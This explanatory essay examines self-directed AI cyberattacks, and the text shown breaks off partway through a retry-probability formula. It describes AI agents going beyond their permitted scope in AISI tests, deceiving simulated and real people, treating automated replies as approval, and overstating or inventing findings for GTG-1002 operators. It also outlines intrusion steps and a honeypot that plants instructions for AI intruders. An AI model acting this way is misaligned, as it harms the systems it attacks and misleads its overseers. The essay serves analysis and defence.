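# Self-directed AI cyberattacks: how they adapt in real time, and when small vulnerabilities lead to large disruptions

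## What an attack consists of, and the claim about AI attackers

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to enter, misuse or shut down computer systems without their owners' permission. For most of the history of cyberattacks, a person chose each step or a programmer wrote the steps into a program before releasing it. In a self-directed AI cyberattack, an AI system chooses the steps itself and changes its plan based on the result of each one. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* describes one such attack in July 2026, when a model that OpenAI was testing broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Whether such attacks could also turn small flaws into large disruptions, such as stopping hospitals or payments, depends largely on ordinary facts about how intrusions work.

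### One intrusion, from start to finish

A hypothetical wholesaler has thirty employees and supplies medicines to sixty veterinary clinics. It has a website, a file server, an accounts system, and an order system that warehouse staff check each morning to see what to pack.

The attacker begins with reconnaissance, which means gathering information to use later. From a job advertisement, the attacker learns which software the firm's staff use to work from home. The attacker also finds that one of the firm's internet-facing servers once hosted a form for suppliers. The firm dropped the form two years ago, but nobody has switched the server off or updated it since.

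That server has a vulnerability, a flaw or misconfiguration that lets someone do what the system's owner did not intend. An exploit is the code or action that uses a vulnerability. The software's maker disclosed this flaw and published a fix eight months ago, but the wholesaler never installed it. The time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its repair on a given system is called the patch window, and the wholesaler's has lasted eight months so far. If the attacker had used the flaw before a fix existed, it would have been a zero-day, and no firm could have installed a patch for it.

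The exploit gives the attacker a foothold, the first access inside the target. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals and methods, lists other ways to get one, including deceptive emails, connections that belong to a trusted supplier, and valid accounts. To use a valid account, an attacker needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves a user's identity to a system. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password may not need a software flaw.

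At the wholesaler, the attacker's foothold is the account that ran the old supplier form, which can read a few folders and do little else. A careless setting on the server lets the attacker turn this limited access into full control of the machine, a step known as privilege escalation. The attacker can then read every file on it, including a script that copies data to the file server each night and has the password written in it.

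The next step is lateral movement, in which the attacker goes from one compromised machine or account to others. The backup account's password opens both the file server and the order system, because the person who created the account gave it broad rights to save time. According to MITRE ATT&CK, attackers who use legitimate credentials and the system's own tools may be harder to notice than those who install their own software. At the wholesaler, a login by the backup account at three in the morning looks like the nightly backup.

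The last part of the attack is its effect. The attacker could copy the customer list and leave, or make the order database unreadable and demand money to restore it. In the second case, the warehouse staff would arrive on Monday unable to see what to pack.

A busy administrator might give low priority to fixing a forgotten server, a careless setting, a password in a script or an account with too many rights. Together, they form an attack path, a sequence of weaknesses, credentials and permissions that leads from a foothold to a goal. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, notes that a vulnerability does harm only when someone is able to exploit it and has a path to reach it. Removing the password from the script would have closed this path, though perhaps not every other one.

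Five stages are a simplification. MITRE ATT&CK divides an intrusion by the attacker's purpose at each point, and includes purposes that the wholesaler story skips, such as hiding, keeping access over time, and communicating with machines already under control. It calls these purposes tactics. The October 2026 release for company networks has 15 tactics and, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), 227 techniques for achieving them. Texts written before April 2026 list 14 tactics because MITRE ATT&CK split the one about evading defences in two that month.

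The stages also don't follow a strict order. According to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, an attacker can use information from reconnaissance to plan the way in, set priorities once inside and direct further reconnaissance. The attacker at the wholesaler had to look around again after every move, and much of an intrusion consists of attackers working out where they are.

### Agents, loops and harnesses

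A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself it can describe how to log on to a server but cannot log on to one. It becomes able to act when other software carries out its requests and returns the results, and the combination is an agent. The software developer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, who had gathered 211 competing definitions from other people, settled on a short one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.)

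The software surrounding the model is called the harness. Suppose an agent had carried out the intrusion at the wholesaler. The harness sends the model a text containing the goal, a description of the available tools (run a command, read a file, fetch a web page) and a record of events so far. The model replies with a request, such as to log on to the file server with the backup account. The harness carries out the request and adds the server's response, either a list of folders or a refusal, to the record. It then sends the longer record back to the model, which makes another request. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches its goal or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

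A refused action returns information to the loop, just as a successful one does. In the hosted service that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, the model receives an error message even when the environment where it runs its code crashes, and it can then try again in a fresh environment.

Definitions of an agent differ slightly. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single call to a model, with no outside action, as the most trivial case of an agent. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires a loop, and classes a system that answers once and stops as a text generator. The stricter definition is more useful for describing attacks. A criminal who pastes an error message into a chatbot, reads the advice and types the next command is running the loop by hand, at human speed and with human judgement at every turn, whereas an agent's harness runs it automatically.

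Besides passing messages back and forth, a harness controls which tools the model may use, how the agent recovers from failures and when it must stop. Some harnesses include a verifier, which checks independently whether the agent has accomplished its task, since the model's own report of success may be false. Harnesses also manage memory. A long intrusion produces more output than a model can read at once, and a password found at the twelfth step may not matter until the three-hundredth. Anthropic keeps the full record outside the model's context window because nobody can reliably predict which parts later steps will need.

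An agent's ability therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a harness that suits one model may not suit the next. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so engineers built context resets into the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had this tendency, so the resets became useless. When one pairing of model and harness fails, that is only weak evidence about how the next will perform.

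A self-directed attack agent chooses its own attack steps towards a goal, without a human deciding each one. A person may still have picked the victim, written down the goal and paid for the computing, but the goal doesn't have to come from a person. Willison considered adding to his definition that a user sets the goal, then decided against it because one model can already set goals for another.

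Agents can also be attacked. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks against agents as well as the use of agents in attack and defence. The two overlap when an intruder takes over an agent that a firm has given access to its systems. The claim about large disruptions concerns agents as attackers.

### Vulnerability, compromise and disruption

Saying that a firm "got hacked" can mean several different things, and people arguing about AI attackers often switch between these meanings.

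A vulnerability is only a weakness. Most of the definitions of *vulnerability* in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms cover procedures and internal controls as well as software. The wholesaler's habit of leaving retired servers running is also a vulnerability by that standard. Several of the definitions also include weaknesses that an event could trigger without anyone meaning to exploit them.

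A compromise has occurred when someone has gained access without permission. The definitions under NIST's *compromise* entry centre on the unauthorised disclosure, modification or use of data. One of them calls a compromise a judgement on the preponderance of the evidence, which fits how firms learn of intrusions: the wholesaler would have to infer from its logs what the intruder had seen. (Two of the definitions also take in the destruction or loss of an object, so official usage overlaps somewhat with the next term.)

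A disruption stops a service people rely on. NIST's *disruption* entry describes an unplanned event that leaves a system inoperable for a length of time. Its examples are power outages, unavailable networks and damaged equipment, none of which requires an attacker. *Disruption (glossary)* in SEBoK, a systems engineering reference, also includes failures that arise from the interaction of two or more components that each performed as designed.

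A vulnerability can exist without a compromise, and a compromise and a disruption can each occur without the other. The wholesaler had a vulnerability for eight months without being compromised. If the attacker copies the customer list and leaves, there is a compromise, but every clinic still gets its delivery. If a digger cuts the power cable outside the warehouse, deliveries stop without a break-in. In a mixed case, the owner discovers the intruder on the file server, cannot tell how far the intrusion has gone, and shuts everything down, including an order system the attacker had not yet touched. Deliveries then stop because of the owner's decision.

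The name of the last tactic in MITRE ATT&CK, "Impact", can be misleading because it covers both attacks that make systems unavailable and attacks that quietly alter data while business appears to go on as usual. An attacker can therefore reach the final stage without stopping anything. Similarly, when an agent takes full control of a practice network, researchers learn something about compromise, but they need further evidence to say what would have stopped working, for whom, and for how long.

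NIST's definitions of disruption set no minimum size, though one version requires an "unacceptable" length of time. Two days without deliveries is serious for sixty veterinary clinics, but few other people would notice. A disruption becomes large when many people with no connection to the attacked firm lose something they depend on.

### The argument in five premises

In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, the security specialists Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) argue that agents can hack autonomously, at computer speed and scale, and can chain together the parts of an operation. In their view, an agent can be useful to an attacker without beating skilled humans at everything, as long as it excels in speed, scale, scope or sophistication, and they expect agents to excel eventually in all four. They also think defenders can no longer count on having time to install fixes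 after a vulnerability becomes known. However, they call the developments they describe speculation and acknowledge that attacks may not evolve as they fear.

Adkins and colleagues are writing about attacks, and they leave out how the failure of one system would bring down others. Getting from capable attackers to large disruptions takes extra steps. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

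1. Agents can choose attack steps without a human. At the wholesaler, an agent would have to get from the forgotten server to the order system with nobody telling it what to try next.
2. Agents revise those steps faster than defenders respond. This premise compares two speeds. An agent that needs an hour to find a way round an obstacle is fast against a firm that reads its logs on Mondays, and slow against software that locks an account within seconds.
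3. Agents combine weaknesses that are minor one by one. The agent would have to see that a password in a backup script and an account with too many rights amount, together, to control of the order system.
4. The access gained can spread to many machines, or reach one on which many depend. Perhaps other wholesalers run the same outdated software and the agent can enter them too. Or perhaps a single supplier hosts the order systems of three hundred wholesalers, and the agent gets into the supplier. Such a supplier is a shared dependency, a component or service on which many otherwise separate systems rely.
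5. When those machines fail, the failure spreads before anyone contains it. Clinics that cannot order from one wholesaler turn to another, whose systems then buckle under the extra demand, and so on down the line. This is a cascade, in which one failure causes others, which cause more. A week's stock on the clinics' shelves, or staff who can take orders by telephone, might halt it on the first day.

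A large disruption by this route requires all five conditions, though there are other routes, as the example of the digger and the power cable shows. If the first three hold and the fourth fails, the result is many separate break-ins that are costly in total but each confined to one victim. If only the fifth fails, an attacker may gain wide access and even shut down a lot at once, but engineers can repair the outage within hours.

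If the five premises are read as conditions on a single attack, the chance that the attack meets all five is the chance that it meets the first, multiplied by the chance that it meets each later one given that it met those before. As an illustration rather than an estimate, if the chance at each step were 80%, the product would be about 33%, and if it were 30%, the product would be about 0.24%.

Even if each attack has a low chance of causing a large disruption, the overall risk can be high when attacks take little money or effort to repeat. Scale is one of the four dimensions that Adkins and colleagues list. If one attack in ten thousand met all five conditions, ten thousand independent attempts would have a 63% chance of causing at least one large disruption. Real attempts are not independent, because a fix that blocks one may block thousands of others, and a flaw in widely used software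 may let thousands succeed together.

The premises also differ in how well the evidence supports them. The first three concern what agents can do, in some cases compared with defenders, and researchers can study much of this both in tests on practice networks and in real intrusions. The last two depend heavily on how organisations have built and connected their systems. Researchers can't responsibly bring down a power grid to see how far the failure spreads, so the evidence for these two comes mostly from accidents, earlier malicious software and mathematical models.

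## What separates a self-directed agent from fixed malware

The first premise of the argument is that agents can choose attack steps without a human. Older malicious software also runs without a human, so automation alone doesn't distinguish an agent from it, and the premise needs a more exact meaning. Fixed malware is malicious software whose developers wrote its methods and decision rules before they released it. A competent developer could write fixed malware that finds the wholesaler's forgotten server, uses the old flaw, searches the machine for passwords and tries each one on the file server, all without human involvement.

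### Who chooses, and whether the results matter

Attacks differ in who chooses the next step and in whether the plan changes with what they turn up. Together, these two differences give six kinds of attack:

| Who chooses the next step | The plan stays the same | The plan changes with what the attack turns up |
|---|---|---|
| The author, in advance | Malware that runs one list of commands on every machine | Malware that checks each machine and picks a matching exploit |
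| A human operator, during the attack | A person who repeats one routine on every victim | A gang that explores each network by hand |
| A model, during the attack | A program that gets commands from a model once and runs them | A self-directed attack agent |

Only the attack agent in the bottom right-hand cell counts as self-directed. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* uses a looser definition, in which agentic AI acts "without constant human oversight". This definition allows a person to approve a step occasionally, and at least one well-known case counts as agentic only because of that.

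Self-direction also comes in degrees, depending on what the agent is free to decide. An agent that can choose its steps is told to copy a wholesaler's customer list and decides how to do it. If it can also choose its targets, it is told to make money and picks the wholesaler itself. An agent that could choose its aim would act on a purpose nobody had given it. *Emergent cyber behavior*, by the security company Irregular, describes a risk of this last kind, in which an agent that a firm deploys for ordinary work inside its network becomes an attacker through its own decisions, without any outsider hijacking it.

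An operator can grant these freedoms, but an agent can also act outside its operator's limits. The evidence for these two cases is quite different.

### Cases near the boundary

Fixed malware can adapt, but only within rules its author wrote in advance. A worm, which is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, might carry two hundred exploits, check what software each machine runs and use whichever exploit fits. Twenty yes-or-no checks are enough to create over a million possible routes through the program, but the author wrote every check and every response to it. If a server reacts in a way the author did not foresee, the worm can only fall back on a default, such as giving up or trying the next machine.

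Polymorphic malware changes its appearance to evade scanners that look for known code, but its plan stays the same. Language models have made such disguises easier to produce. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that suspected Russian attackers used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain harmless filler code written by a model, but the model had no part in choosing the attack steps. LONGSTREAM has 32 separate pieces of code that check the computer's daylight saving setting, apparently just to look innocent.

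HONESTCUE belongs with fixed malware because the AI model it uses never bases its output on anything the program has found, though it is harder to classify because the model generates new code during the attack. The malware, which Google's analysts first saw in September 2025, sends a request to Google's Gemini model and runs the code it receives. The request is always the same, and the code always downloads another piece of malware and starts it. Google Threat Intelligence Group suspected that HONESTCUE came from a single person or small group still trying out the idea.

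Human-operated ransomware is the opposite case. People explore the victim's network themselves, decide where to go next, and make files unreadable so that they can demand money to restore them. They may adapt better than any current agent, but the attack takes their time and attention at every step.

Ukraine's computer emergency response team found the Russian malware LameHug in July 2025. According to Adkins and colleagues, it used a language model to generate commands for reconnaissance and data theft in real time. That alone does not show that the commands responded to the target. The malware contains an agent only if the results go back to the model before it generates the next command. If LameHug merely runs the commands and sends the stolen files to its operators, the model has no results on which to base revisions.

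PROMPTSPY, malware that attacks Android phones, uses a language model in a loop to choose its actions. The security company ESET first identified it, and Google Threat Intelligence Group later examined it more closely. The malware sends a Gemini model a goal and a description of what is on the phone's screen. The model returns an action, such as a tap or swipe at a given position, and the malware carries it out. Early reports described the malware using this loop only to keep its app pinned in the phone's list of recent apps. Because the goal comes from a separate part of the program rather than the main prompt, Google's analysts infer that the developers meant to use the loop for other tasks too. Nobody has reported PROMPTSPY carrying out a long intrusion this way.

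Other parts of PROMPTSPY are ordinary fixed malware. For example, a prewritten routine blocks the uninstall button when the device's owner tries to remove the program. A single program can therefore be self-directed in one function and fixed in the rest, and the label "AI malware" doesn't distinguish between them.

### GTG-1002: a campaign with human approval points

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its programming agent, Claude Code. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work.

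Humans still made several of the most important decisions. They chose the target organisations and approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to reach further systems, and the final selection of data to take. In one example, the model spent one to four hours surveying a target, finding a flaw, and preparing and using an exploit, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval. In another, the model worked on a database for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Human work made up roughly 1% to 14% of the total time in these examples.

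These percentages measure labour, which is a poor guide to control. A person who spends ten minutes deciding whether an attack goes ahead has more control over it than a model that spends four hours preparing it. In GTG-1002, programmers fixed the order of the phases in the harness, which tracked the attack and moved it from one phase to the next. Operators decided at certain points whether to continue. Between those points the attack was self-directed, and the model had considerable freedom to choose the steps. For example, it worked out which stolen credentials opened which services and chose which internal systems to try next based on what it had found.

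Anthropic doubted that the operators could have dropped the approvals, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Mistaking public information for a secret is the more serious error for an attacker, because nothing in the target's network corrects it. An agent that tries a false password is refused and can correct itself, though it loses some time. These errors came from a 2025 model, so they are weak evidence of how often later models would fail.

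The campaign also shows how loosely people use the word "autonomous". Adkins and colleagues wrote that a criminal whose case Anthropic reported in August 2025 used Claude to automate the entire attack process. But Anthropic's November report, apparently referring to the same case, says humans were "very much in the loop" and directed the operations.

Critics have questioned the evidence for GTG-1002. *Anthropic's AI attack story* points out that Anthropic published no network addresses, domain names, file fingerprints or log extracts, which other defenders would need to look for the same intruder. Outsiders therefore can't verify the attribution, the number of targets or the 80–90% figure, all of which come from Anthropic, the company that sells the model.

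Anthropic cites the request rate of several per second as evidence of the model's autonomy. A person couldn't have typed each request that fast, but the harness could have sent prewritten ones at the same speed, so the rate doesn't show how many of the choices the model made. The detailed account of what operators approved is more informative, but nobody outside the company has been able to check it.

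Findings from Google Threat Intelligence Group make Anthropic's account more plausible. As of February 2026, Google had found a tool that could supposedly generate and run autonomous agents, but no evidence that anyone had used these capabilities in real attacks. By May, it reported that a suspected Chinese group had used agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One agent kept a running record of what it had learned about the target and used its own reasoning to switch between reconnaissance tools. This activity covers only the early part of an intrusion, finding and confirming weaknesses, so it does not confirm Anthropic's account.

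### An agent with no approval points

The agent that the security company Symantec described on 21 October 2026 has no approval points. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Symantec's researchers found it with a honeypot, a decoy system for studying attackers. This one imitated an unprotected AI service. The agent's operators look for such services to run it on somebody else's model, so the owner pays the bill and the operators are harder to trace.

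The honeypot captured the agent's full instructions. They list about 74 tools and allow up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The agent's work includes scanning the internet for victims, breaking in, stealing credentials, installing cryptocurrency-mining software, and returning to machines whose owners have cleaned them. The operators have given up much more control than GTG-1002 did. They set the aim and leave the steps and the choice of victims to the model.

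However, the honeypot did not run the agent's tools, so the researchers know what the operators told the agent to do but did not observe it doing any of this to a victim. The figure of 100,000 is a limit set in the instructions, not a count of actions taken. The instructions also don't show whether a model could sustain such a campaign or would go astray as Claude did for GTG-1002.

According to Symantec, none of the techniques are new, and the model works as "a reasoning engine that plans and drives the attack", while conventional program modules do the scanning, exploitation and mining. Most of the agent's code could therefore appear in fixed malware. The difference is that the operators let the model decide which module to use, against whom, and in what order. In Symantec's view, this lowers the skill that a broad campaign requires, since an operator can now supply a goal instead of a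 plan.

### Targets that nobody requested

GTG-1002 and the Symantec agent had operators who wanted an attack, but agents have also attacked systems that their operators had not asked them to touch. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, studied this behavior in GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model in September 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI gave the model a cybersecurity exercise in a setting that other language models simulated entirely, to see whether it would go beyond the exercise and carry out a supply-chain attack. In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people then install.

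GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and zero for the older GPT-5.5. However, Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI gave GPT-5.5 a smaller set of tests. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive the simulated developers or used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

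AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the figures measure what the model attempts, not what a customer would see. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that the model often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A clear "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, but when AISI tried stricter instructions that limited the scope to listed, local parts of the environment, the model still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet. According to Eastern Eye, it sometimes recognised that an action was out of scope but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly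 forbidden it.

AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation. The model may have noticed that its surroundings were artificial, and if it believed that no real developer was at the other end, it may have attacked more freely. But agents have also gone after real targets. In an exercise that became an incident in July 2026, AISI ran seven models through 122 attempts at simulated networks and gave them internet access so that they could download tools. OpenAI says that investigators identified 19 events outside the permitted boundary, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another laboratory's models. Some agents tried to deceive real people, which nobody had instructed them to do.

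The difficulty of the tasks may partly explain this behaviour. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports AISI's view that near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking solutions. But in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

Newer models do not necessarily stray more than older ones. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also covers a simulation of 54,218 tasks that produced 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, behaved better overall in that simulation, although it searched for credentials more often. AISI built its scenarios around a type of misconduct known from earlier incidents, so the 29.2% figure does not estimate how often the model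 would attack someone during ordinary work.

In all of AISI's cases, the agents went beyond their permitted targets while pursuing their assigned aim of finishing the exercise. The same was true of the intrusion at Hugging Face, which had no malicious operator. This behaviour is alarming, but it isn't evidence that an agent had adopted an aim of its own. It does mean that a self-directed attack can begin without anyone wanting one, which would be very unusual for fixed malware because its author had to write the attack.

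### How predictable was the old malware?

Predictability only partly separates agents from older malware. A worm with two hundred exploits could surprise any defender who had not studied it, and agents have habits that defenders can learn. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded with high confidence that a model had helped criminals write one exploit, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and a made-up severity score. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available tools.

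Researchers have used agents' habits to detect them. *Hunting for AI hackers* describes a honeypot with instructions hidden where an intruder would read them. A conventional bot would probably ignore the instructions and carry on with its prewritten sequence, according to a version of the account on SafeAI Pro. A person might also ignore them or become suspicious, but a language model is more likely to obey.

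So the objection is right about techniques, and defenders can expect to recognise much of what an agent does. It is weaker about which steps an agent will combine on a particular network. The best evidence on this is a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that its builders had tried to secure and into which they had deliberately planted no attack route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published in December, describes the test. The models received only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. To succeed, the models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the services they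 encountered, and built or repaired their own tools.

This result has many limitations as a forecast of real attacks. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were on duty, the network was small and had no cloud services, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Most of these limitations don't affect the narrower question of where the steps came from. Nobody had given the models a route, because the builders had not intended one to exist.

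Fixed malware and self-directed agents differ in when the logic of a particular attack is created. A developer works out the logic of fixed malware before release, while an agent's model generates it during the attack, from the goal, the available tools and whatever the target has just revealed. The model is also fixed in one sense, because training set its weights, the numbers that determine its output, before the attack began. The same weights with the same input and the same random choices will produce the same action. But nobody wrote rules about the wholesaler's backup account into those weights, and nobody can read such rules out of them. Adkins and colleagues think that even the search for new vulnerabilities could happen during the attack instead of months earlier.

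The difference matters most when defenders obtain a copy. With enough patience, an analyst can take a worm apart and list every rule it will follow until its operators send new ones. Symantec's researchers had the complete instructions for the agent they found, including its purpose, its tools and its limit on actions. They still could not have learned from those instructions what steps it would take against the wholesaler, because nobody had worked them out yet.

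## How an agent adapts during an attack

The agent that Symantec found would have to work out its steps through real-time adaptation, which means changing its plan during an attack in response to what it has just found on the target. The argument's second premise is that agents adapt faster than defenders respond. Whether that is true depends on how quickly an agent can revise its plan and how often the new plan is better.

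### The loop

Suppose an agent at the wholesaler has found the backup account's password and tries it on the accounts system, which refuses the login. An error message that the password is wrong suggests that somebody has changed it, so the agent might look for a newer copy. If the message is instead that the account can't log in from this machine, the password is probably right and the location is probably the problem. In both cases, the agent uses the result to form a hypothesis about the cause, then chooses an action that would work if the hypothesis were true. It reads the next result, revises the hypothesis if necessary, and keeps a record so that it doesn't repeat failed ideas.

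Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Adversary*, a study of agents moving through a practice Windows network, write this loop as four operations. At step t, a planner uses its memory m, its background knowledge K and the goal G to choose an action a:

aₜ = Plan(mₜ, K, G)

The action changes the network from state sₜ₋₁ to state sₜ and returns feedback f:

(sₜ, fₜ) = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

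A judge compares the feedback with the goal. It returns a verdict j and a decision d, which is to continue, revise, submit the result or halt:

(jₜ, dₜ) = Judge(fₜ, G, mₜ)

All of this goes into memory for the next step:

mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, fₜ, aₜ, jₜ, dₜ)

The planner receives feedback but cannot observe the state directly, and two very different states can produce the same feedback. A login may be refused because the password is out of date, or because an administrator has noticed the intruder and disabled the account. An agent that assumes the password is out of date will keep trying while the administrator watches.

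The judge is meant to catch such mistakes. In this experiment it ran on the same model as the planner, so it was probably better at detecting when the planner had lost track of its task than at catching errors the model itself tends to make.

### Learning within, between and after attacks

The model's weights don't change during an attempt, so an agent learns only through the record of its actions and their results. If the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, drops a refused login from that record, the agent may try the same password again an hour later.

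Agents can also learn from one another, as they did in the intrusion at Hugging Face, when a harness or a shared message board adds one agent's findings to another's record. The second agent can then avoid repeating the first one's failures, but it may also inherit a false finding that isn't marked as false. Mamun and colleagues faced a related problem when they merged several rounds of reconnaissance into one map of the network. Their procedure ranks observed facts above inferred ones, but it also keeps the highest confidence score an item received in any round, so one overconfident round can determine the final score.

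Training is slower, and an agent can't improve itself this way halfway through an intrusion at the wholesaler. A developer changes the model's weights, and the next version starts with abilities the previous one lacked. A defender who has studied how agents behaved in spring may therefore face a rather different one by autumn.

The human operator can learn too, and in a real case it's easy to credit the agent with an improvement that a person made between attacks.

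### JadePuffer

The most detailed public record of an agent adapting during a criminal attack comes from the cloud security company Sysdig, which named the operator of a late June 2026 extortion attack JadePuffer. *JADEPUFFER*, Sysdig's report (Clark, 2026), calls the attack the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish.

The agent first broke into a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, through a vulnerability that CISA had listed in May 2025 as exploited. It searched the server for credentials and looked for other services it could reach. It then attacked a second server, which held a company's database and the settings for its services. It encrypted 1,342 configuration items there, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It sent more than 600 payloads (pieces of code for the target to run) during the operation.

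The agent generated an encryption key, displayed it once, and never stored or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying. The agent's code also contained a claim that the agent had copied the data elsewhere before deleting it, but Clark found no evidence of a copy.

In the best-known adaptation, the agent created an administrator account for itself but failed to log in with it. Twelve seconds later, it tested two possible explanations at once. Thirty-one seconds after the failed login, it used corrected code to delete the faulty account and create a new one by a different method. The login succeeded 11 seconds later.

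The agent made other corrections in the same way. When a service replied in an unexpected format, the agent wrote its next request to read that format. When a forged login token failed because the owner had replaced a well-known default key, the agent dropped that approach and used others. Replacing the key had closed only one of several ways in.

The agent made one correction in 31 seconds, but an attack consists of many steps. In the same operation, it spent about eight minutes on a single survey of what the database account would let it reach. The 31-second correction therefore doesn't support the conclusion of Roey Eliyahu, head of the security company Salt Security, who is quoted in ITPro's *'It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* and thinks defenders now have seconds rather than hours between the first warning and serious damage.

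### Was a model driving, and who was directing it?

Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions or the model at work, so it had to infer both from the code that arrived. Clark gives four grounds for this inference, some much stronger than others.

Comments in the code explained the reason for each of the agent's actions, which people rarely do in commands they will use once. These explanations alone show that a model wrote the code, though perhaps weeks before the attack. But some comments also ranked this victim's databases by value and identified the largest, and nobody could have written those before seeing the databases.

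The speed and accuracy of the corrections are better evidence. A fixed program can retry within milliseconds, but its author would have had to foresee each of these failures. A person could have diagnosed them, but is unlikely to have done so in half a minute each time. A person pasting errors into a chatbot might make one correction that quickly, but probably not a whole session of them.

Clark also reports that the intruder read ordinary text planted on the target and acted in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. The same thing happened in sessions weeks apart. This could be the strongest evidence, but Clark doesn't disclose what the text said or what the intruder did, so outsiders can't judge it.

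The last piece of evidence offered is the payment address in the ransom note, which is a standard example in Bitcoin's documentation. A model might have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins, and the operator may have supplied it. Clark doesn't say which explanation is right, so it is odd to count the address as evidence.

Sysdig has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells tools for detecting attacks on running systems and its report recommends that kind of detection. But it also published code, timestamps and network addresses that other defenders can check, which Anthropic did not do for GTG-1002. I would treat the claim that a model chose most of the steps as well supported, but I would treat the claim to be the "first" as marketing until somebody has looked for earlier cases.

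The word "end-to-end" needs more qualification. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark says that a person chose the victim, set up the servers behind the attack and pointed the agent at its target. The agent also logged in to the victim's database with a powerful credential that it had not found during the attack. Clark's report lists the credential's origin as unknown, while CyberScoop takes this as a sign that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in. The operation's most valuable step, moving from the first server to the second, may therefore not have depended on anything the agent discovered.

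Scholes (2026), in *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*, describes an objection from Aaron Walton, an analyst at Expel, another security vendor. Walton argues that a human operator directed the model, and that accounts that omit this make the attack sound more automatic than it was. He thinks the operator was an amateur, because nobody made sure the decryption key survived.

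Walton is right that a person chose the victim, but the lost key is evidence that no one closely directed the steps. An operator who reviewed the encryption code before it ran would have had a strong financial reason to notice that it discarded the key. The two sides are mostly talking about different decisions. A person chose the aim and the target, and the model apparently chose how to carry out the attack.

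JadePuffer returned to the same Langflow server in July. After a download failed, the agent wrote six scripts in about five and a half minutes, each correcting a fault in the one before, until it had a way to run its program on the underlying machine (Clark, 2026, *JADEPUFFER evolves*). The program was new, purpose-built ransomware that protected its keys in a way that would let the operator restore a paying victim's files. Clark attributes such changes to an operator investing in better tools between campaigns. The agent corrected its scripts during the attack, but a person probably had to notice the earlier mistake that had made paying the ransom useless.

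### What a retry is worth

An agent that can try again cheaply doesn't need a high chance of success each time. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1−p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1−p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, an agent that makes five attempts has a 96.9% chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance is 5% per attempt, 59 attempts are enough to pass 95%, and at 31 seconds each they would take about half an hour.

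This calculation leaves out the defenders. Let d be the probability that they detect an attempt and end the attack before that attempt can succeed. Each attempt then has three possible results: detection, with probability d; success, with probability (1−d)p; or a failure that nobody notices, after which the agent tries again. If the agent can try as often as it likes, unnoticed failures only postpone the outcome, and the chance that it succeeds before defenders stop it is

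(1−d)p / [d + (1−d)p]

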